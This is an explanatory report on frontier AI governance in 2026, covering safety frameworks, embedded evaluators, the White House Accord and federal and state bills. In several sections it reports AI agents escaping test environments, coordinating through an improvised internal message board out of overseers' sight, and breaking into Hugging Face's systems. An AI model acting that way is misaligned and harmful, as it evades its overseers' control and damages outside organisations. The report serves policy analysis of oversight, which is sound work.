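Practices that begin inside companies can later become law. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and one company piloted the first that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 12 had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then California's SB 53 required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the European Union's code of practice called for its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. The timing and the shared vocabulary suggest that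 lawmakers borrowed from the companies. Lawmakers also left much of the content to the companies. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets the developer choose them.

Finally, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful developer can reduce the risk from the whole industry, including from models it didn't build. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and the public can use its risk analyses to oversee all developers. He calls this a "race to the top". His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so.

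Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade if the practices at the "top" are inadequate, because Anthropic then encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster in exchange for safety measures that won't be enough. He thinks the recruitment effect is usually good, though he worries a bit that candidates will cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic and so mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

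In Gan's model, a third racing lab raises the estimate of the risk from 53% to 75%, even if the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same. A careful third lab's example would have to make the other two much safer to cancel out the extra competition. This comparison is too harsh if a less careful company would otherwise have taken that lab's place, as people at Anthropic would presumably reply.

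Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that Amodei's warnings are a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power. Karpf's argument is a good reason for outsiders to check what Anthropic does, but a weaker objection to the particular measures it has adopted, which might be useful whatever its motives.

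### From capability threshold to halt

METR found nine common elements in the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards | 9 |
| Full elicitation | How it will avoid underestimating a model in tests | 7 |
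| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How it will stop unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a model because safeguards aren't ready | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop work on a model for the same reason | 8 |
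| Accountability | Who will check that it follows the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Only six companies had all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

To address the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer begins with a threat model, a plausible route from an AI ability to a catastrophe, and chooses a point on that route as its threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to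 the right equipment.

The developer then tests the model. Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials of how much it helped novices and a comparison of its answers to biology questions with those of experts. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, because a less thorough test could miss that the model has crossed a threshold.

Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and to protect the model with appropriate security during development. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards against the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. This matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If the safeguards aren't ready, the halt conditions apply. Meta's are among the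 plainest. It will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and it can't mitigate the risk.

Other labs put the line in different places. Anthropic's policy of late 2025 set it at models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind sets it at models whose help to people with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind's test requires some estimate of how many people would try, so the same model could cross one lab's threshold and not another's. All three labs also cover cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but only Google DeepMind's framework lists harmful manipulation.

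Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but in September 2026 Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* described it as still requiring more safeguards when models reach specified thresholds of capability and risk.

The weak point is that the developer makes nearly all the judgments. It decides what counts as "meaningful" help and when it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk, and it can revise the framework. Legal duties may do little to change this. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own policy, and he takes this as a sign that labs will, if necessary, give the state one document and work from another.

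### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

A framework sets out when a lab should stop if a particular model is too dangerous, but not how fast the industry should go. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

His reasons are that AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer of 2026, and that the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him today's failures would be catastrophic in stronger models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these failures from them. He now believes an extra year or two could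 greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

The plan has three steps, which the parties need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
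3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Only the first step is within one company's power. Amodei compares it to placing bank supervisors alongside a bank's own employees. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, follow decisions about building and deploying it, and talk to staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators can use this access to verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, find blind spots and report incidents. Both Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work. But there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they report it, and no settled way to fund them.

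Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said within days that his company would adopt the same kind of access. Others offered support without making the same commitment. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right but said the details needed work. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent a model from causing harm inside the lab.

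The most detailed arrangement so far is METR's at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute a redaction in public if it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

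METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

The terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Experts also worry that each company still chooses its own evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the labs have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect even if they have nothing else to hide. The exclusion of model architecture supports his view, since trade secrets can also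 bear on how dangerous a model is. METR's right to object in public partly makes up for this, because readers will at least know if Anthropic removes something important.

On 30 November Amodei proposed principles for legislation and announced further voluntary steps by Anthropic. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period it won't use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, which gives its researchers time to study it.

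Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic's own 14 days. The difference gives some indication of how much longer a lab will wait if its rivals must wait too, although Anthropic presents the 14 days as a trial and may extend them.

### The White House Accord

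On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and prevent models from hacking or gaining access they shouldn't have.
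- **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor** assesses whether the controls are operating properly.
- **An independent committee of the board** oversees the internal team and the auditor and receives their reports.

A company that drops one of these layers faces no penalty under the Accord. The signatories agreed only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The layers also let each company design its own controls. An auditor could find that every control works as designed and still think the design too weak for the model. The chain of people who hear about that concern would end with a director of the company.

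Still, the Accord brings in companies that hadn't matched Amodei's promise, and it gives boards a specific job. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could make the Accord's general language specific enough for an auditor to measure compliance. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

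### Ten concerned employees

Frameworks, evaluators and the Accord all depend on the consent of a company's leaders. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, considers what employees could do without much of that consent. He imagines a company in a great hurry that sometimes talks about the risks of AI, but where only about ten employees take seriously the danger that the company's own models will work against it. Greenblatt's Plan D describes much the same situation.

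Shlegeris argues that in many start-ups, people who want something done can do it unless someone objects strongly enough to stop them. Ten people could therefore get safety measures adopted without first convincing management that the danger is real, as long as letting them continue is less trouble than firing them.

The team's measures must use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3% of the company's compute. The measures must also be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will reverse anything that makes other people's work harder. The team can take on complicated work as long as nobody outside the team has to deal with the complications.

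He doesn't think this would make AI safe by the standards a cautious developer might set, such as a chance below 1% that its AI systems escape in the first year of use, but he thinks ten people are much better than none. Sympathetic outsiders could also help by doing research that the ten can easily use. If the careless company is clearly ahead, Shlegeris suggests, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research the leader can import, even if that means doing less to reduce the risks from their own models. On this account, a careful lab can have influence without being first, as long as someone at the leading company will use its work.

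Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make anyone's work harder. AI companies run complicated systems under many constraints, and even asking a colleague for information takes up their time. Another commenter agreed, saying that these systems often barely work, so anyone who wants to change one must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. Shah made an exception for some after-the-fact checks, especially if the company also found the results useful. A third participant thought Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most.

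Shah also disputed the 3% figure for the team's share of compute. Ten people would be 1% of about 1,000 researchers, but one participant had argued that they would get a higher share of compute because other teams would see the value of some of their projects. Shah thought 0.3% was more likely, since the company would value their work less than other research. For a company that spends $10bn a year on compute, that is $30m rather than $300m. But Shah also thought the team could do useful work with 0.3%, so the figure isn't central to the disagreement.

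The objection about burdens is more damaging, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives it some support. When on-call staff traced the suspicious activity to the agents' message board in June, the most useful response would have been to halt an evaluation that other people wanted to run. Ten employees with no authority could have raised the alarm, but Shlegeris expects a careless company to reverse the kind of measure that stops a colleague's project. His argument works better for measures that also improve the product or that run in the background. Nobody in the exchange counted how many useful measures fit that description.

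### Naming who decides and who can stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues divide their proposals into what a lab can publish on its own, what it needs a contract for, and what needs a law. For now they ask only for publication, and they think a lab could begin within a week because it wouldn't have to slow down or reveal anything about its models' capabilities.

The first proposal is that the lab write a record of every consequential decision before acting on it. The record states who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. The decision's owner must be a person, since committees tend to leave no one responsible. A public summary omits the challengers' names, so that junior staff can object safely, but includes the name of anyone who overrode a warning. The record covers early decisions as well as releases, including which incidents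 the lab classed as minor. At OpenAI, the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue would have had a named owner and a written reason. Each AI agent would also have an owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

The second is an outside supervisor. Embedded evaluators can inspect and publish, but Rosenbacke and colleagues say bank supervision works for three further reasons: the bank can't cut off the supervisor's pay, the supervisor has a known series of steps for escalating a concern, and the supervisor has the power to act. They would pay AI supervisors from a fund that all participating labs contribute to. A supervisor could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives METR considerable access, but covers only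 inspection and publication.

The third is to publish two durations for each new generation of models: how long the lab took to build it, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review that the team had defined in advance. Neither duration measures how safe a model is, and a long review can still be poor. But if reviews take longer and longer relative to building, a lab may be starting new models before anyone has dealt with the last one's problems. Each lab would therefore also publish a rule on what reviewers must finish before the next step. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar purpose, but it ends on a fixed date even if the researchers haven't answered their questions.

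| Proposal | What a lab can do alone | What needs a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision owner | Keep the record and publish summaries | Binding duty to have someone sign off each decision |
| Outside supervisor | Publish who holds each power and who can override them | Giving the supervisor the right to stop something |
| Times to build and to check | Publish both times and the rule for moving on | Making a halt binding when the lab breaks the rule |

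Making any of this last would then require a law, because a lab that agreed to a contract could decline to renew it. Rosenbacke and colleagues put the binding halt in a contract because a limit on one lab alone would put it at a disadvantage, so several labs would have to accept the same terms. But the antitrust plaintiffs are already suing over agreements among competitors to slow down, and Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support. Labs may therefore need the government's help well before the arrangement becomes law.

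## The view that governments must compel developers

Supporters of regulation want governments to set the rules because a contract between labs binds only those that sign it. They needn't think badly of the people who run the labs, since even a well-meaning company can't make its rivals take the same care.

### What only a government can do

In the three-lab example, a law could get all three labs to take the precaution, and could punish one that secretly cut corners. A rule that costs every lab the same amount can still leave each of them better off than having no rule, which helps to explain why some developers ask for regulation. President Trump finds this request absurd. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* quotes him asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

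A government can also demand evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI chose which days the outside investigators would examine. An official with the right legal powers could also have demanded the records from May.

Another argument appeals to democracy, since most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in a developer's decisions but can vote for legislators. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

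Anthropic has even drafted a federal bill. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, thinks both the large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. This is some evidence that a law is feasible, but less evidence that developers want a strict one. None of the three measures lets anyone stop a model, and a company that helps write a law can try to keep out the parts it finds most inconvenient.

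### From publishing a plan to stopping a model

Legal tools vary widely in force. Most of them appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer would count as "large" if it also had revenue above $50m and spent at least $1bn on AI development over the previous three years. The thresholds for "very large" are $5bn and $10bn. Each tier would have more duties than the one below.

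The bill covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only incidents in which the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carries out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

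**Publication.** The mildest tool is requiring developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This can catch a developer that breaks its own rules, but a developer can comply by writing weak rules and keeping to them. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Outsiders would still need a way to check whether a company follows its framework.

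Incident reporting helps officials learn about failures and notice when several companies have the same problem. In 2026, for example, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. But a developer can only report what it has noticed and understood, and Anthropic found its incidents only when it searched old transcripts. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident does not push companies to look for incidents.

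**Whistleblower protection** covers part of that gap by making it safer for employees to report what their managers would rather keep quiet. It doesn't help with problems that no employee has recognised. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, although the larger draft it came from did. The Act would let any member of the public, including an employee, send the Under Secretary a confidential incident report. But the Under Secretary would have to review only the developers' reports, not the public's, and nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee who sent one.

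**A third-party audit** can find problems that the developer has missed or played down, as long as the auditor sees the right records and knows what to look for.

**Licensing** requires permission in advance. The nearest American proposal is from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a set level of compute would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. This could catch a dangerous product before anyone bought it, but it would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release that one. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to register before they build or run a frontier model, with a fine of $10,000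 a day for failing to do so, but they would only have to state who owns the company and whom to contact.

**Stop authority** is the strongest tool. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
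2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
3. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Before the final order, a court could hear only claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Breaking an order could cost $10m per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

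Such an order could stop a training run, which no auditor or customer can do. But the Secretary would need to hear about the danger in time and be willing to act. The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so no other official could step in on that ground if the Secretary refused.

### The laws compared

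The European Union, California and New York have already passed laws on frontier AI. The table compares them with the FRONTIER Act.

| | Who is covered | What they owe | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (models with "systemic risk") | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
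| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; a framework only from those with annual revenue over $500m | Publish a framework and reports on new models, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | $1m per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue over $500m | Publish a framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations | January 2027 |
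| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Three tiers above 10²⁶ operations | Framework, reports and audits, depending on tier | Under Secretary, licensed auditors, federal and state attorneys general | $1m per violation per day; $10m for breaking a stop order | Framework and first audit one year after enactment |

The European fine is by far the largest for a single breach. A company with a turnover of $10bn could be fined 3% of that, or $300m, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored one duty for a year could owe up to $365m. The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, which neither California nor New York can do under the laws in the table.

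The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office treats Illinois's law, SB 315, as closely related to the California and New York laws. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would instead have let private bodies chosen by the state certify developers that volunteered, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A voluntary scheme depends on how much developers value the reward, so the least careful developers might never apply.

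As developers learn to train models more efficiently, a dangerous model may need fewer operations and fall below any of these compute thresholds. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider such advances when reviewing its threshold, but only allows the threshold to be raised.

### How a compulsory audit would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Very large developers would also need a continuing assessment of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Only an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Under Secretary could carry out this assessment.

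The licensed auditor would report at least every six months, sending its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems, and the auditor would have 7 more days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the auditor later found that a favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have 7 days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

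**Access.** The auditor could ask for unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, as far as "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The developer could impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but the auditor would have to describe any important limits in its report. Under Anthropic's present arrangement, METR can't see the models' architecture. A licensed auditor could argue that it needed to, and the developer would need a reason other than the contract to refuse. If METR disagrees with a redaction in the public version, it can only object in public. Under a licensed audit, officials could challenge the redaction, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on it.

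**Assurance** is how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's result. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The FRONTIER Act requires continuing work but doesn't set a level. The Under Secretary's regulations and each auditor's own plan would determine how hard the auditor looks for deception, so two licensed auditors could give the same verdict based on very different amounts of evidence.

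The auditors would also have to apply an unusual standard. The bill counts safeguards as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected loss of $10bn, so it would pass if the auditor believed its benefits were worth more than that. Estimates of both numbers are very uncertain, and the developer will usually have the most detailed forecast of the benefits. A fixed limit on risk would avoid this problem, but it could block a model that would have done far more good than harm.

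The developer would choose and pay the auditor. For the yearly audit, the bill forbids the developer and auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. For licensed auditors, it leaves the details on conflicts of interest to regulations. A programme like Anthropic's with Accenture, in which both companies expect to invest, would test how broadly officials read such rules.

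Even an auditor with no shares in its client may want to be hired again. There are only a handful of very large developers, so losing one could mean losing much of the business. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the auditor had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives auditors a strong reason to write down every concern. But the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where someone can prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, so a careless auditor would rarely have to pay damages. The shared fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would reduce the pressure to please a client, particularly if somebody other than the developer also chose the auditor.

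The first assessment could also come 18 months or more after the bill becomes law if officials use all the time available. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers have another year from when the first auditor with capacity to take them on is licensed.

### The Hugging Face incident under two laws

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, while the FRONTIER Act was still a draft. Both use nearly the same words to require a developer to report a "critical safety incident", but some small differences matter a lot in this case.

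Under the FRONTIER Act, "loss of control" of a frontier model is enough on its own. Under SB 53, it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injuries from the July attack. Both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. ExploitGym was a test of hacking skill, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI could still dispute whether its agents deceived anyone by using an internal server as a message board, and how much the incident raised the risk of a catastrophe.

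Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true also counts as an incident under both laws. The definition in SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But the damage would have to be catastrophic, and the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused more than $1bn in damage or widespread deaths.

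If the incident qualified, the developer would have 15 days from discovering it to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. State attorneys general could ask to receive these reports too. The table shows the deadlines for two possible starting dates.

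| When the time starts | FRONTIER Act deadline | SB 53 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when staff responded to the alert | 30 June | 12 July |
| 20 July, when staff connected the agents to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

The agents first broke into Hugging Face on 10 July. An official would have had warning only with the earlier date and the shorter deadline, and only if staff had recognised an improvised message board as a loss of control. With the later date, OpenAI's public statement of 21 July would have come before either deadline.

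The outcome therefore depends heavily on a term that the FRONTIER Act doesn't define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control. It compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with the term for a reportable incident in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Officials still hadn't settled the definition of that term four years later. A regulator could help by publishing examples, such as agents communicating through an unauthorised channel.

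A timely report might also have contained little information. According to Counsel Stack, California requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The FRONTIER Act's list is similar, although regulations could add to it. Neither law would automatically give officials the logs. The FRONTIER Act also keeps reports confidential and creates no duty to warn the company under attack. An official who received a report on 30 June would have had to ask good questions quickly to prevent what happened ten days later.

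The FRONTIER Act could have made more difference after the attack. It would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, and the auditor could demand any records reasonably necessary to carry it out. Such an assessment would come much closer to the root-cause inquiry METR has called for than the investigation OpenAI commissioned did.

### Federal bills in December 2026

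By early December 2026, none of the main federal proposals had become law. Obernolte and Trahan began with a 269-page discussion draft in June and later split it into separate bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that they introduced that bill on 23 July and that it went to two House committees. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. By 18 November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

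Trahan has since been reworking it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes. Her version would widen the duty to report incidents. It would also make developers disclose recursive self-improvement (using AI to build new models with little human help) and have auditors check it. Stricter state laws would stay in place.

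Anthropic's draft resembles the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts describes it as an early, private draft that the company has shared with members of Congress. The draft would require testing, published safety plans, reports on new models, incident reports, whistleblower protection and regular outside reviews. It differs from the Act mainly in how the government could block a model.

The draft also requires a foreseeable risk of more than $1bn in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the risk must be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, a shorter list than the FRONTIER Act's. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can order a halt first and defend it afterwards.

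Involving a judge would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked. But it would take time, and the judge would have to assess technical evidence that may be only days old. At Hugging Face, the agents had free access to their target for several days before anyone stopped them, so even a week-long court hearing could be too slow. A short emergency order followed by automatic review would address both problems. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this than Anthropic's draft, although the Secretary who issued the order would also conduct the first review. Anthropic may now accept more than its draft proposes, since Amodei's principles of 30 November include a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days.

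Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been working with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, to revise a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators debated a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would make developers responsible for showing that their models are safe. It would also leave the meaning of "reasonable" open to dispute. That flexibility is useful when techniques change faster than regulations, but it makes it harder for companies to know in advance what they must do.

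By 11 September the senators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Thune told Axios he thought the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). But by 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November Cruz spoke of finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

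Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place to protect the public. It is the only one of these proposals that would stop development without first requiring a finding that a particular model is dangerous. People who think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe see this as its main attraction, because waiting for evidence about each model could mean acting too late.

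Defining the banned systems is difficult. According to WLRN, a summary of the bill describes them as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that are capable enough to dominate humans. Crowell & Moring says the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, access secured systems without authorisation and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one of these were enough, the ban would already cover some existing models, since OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer might not discover that it had built a banned system until the model kept running after someone tried to shut it down.

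All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* notes that Trump will still have his veto and has repeatedly said that little regulation is needed. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A bill with Republican authors therefore has a practical advantage over a stricter one without them.

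### Whether a federal law should replace state laws

Pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, has been the most contested part of the proposals. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Its supporters argue that different rules in every state would slow American companies. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supported the draft, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported. Obernolte's office makes a similar case for a uniform national standard.

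The opponents include the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, said states had acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. He called restricting them a "generational mistake". The dispute had begun before the draft. In December 2025 an executive order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

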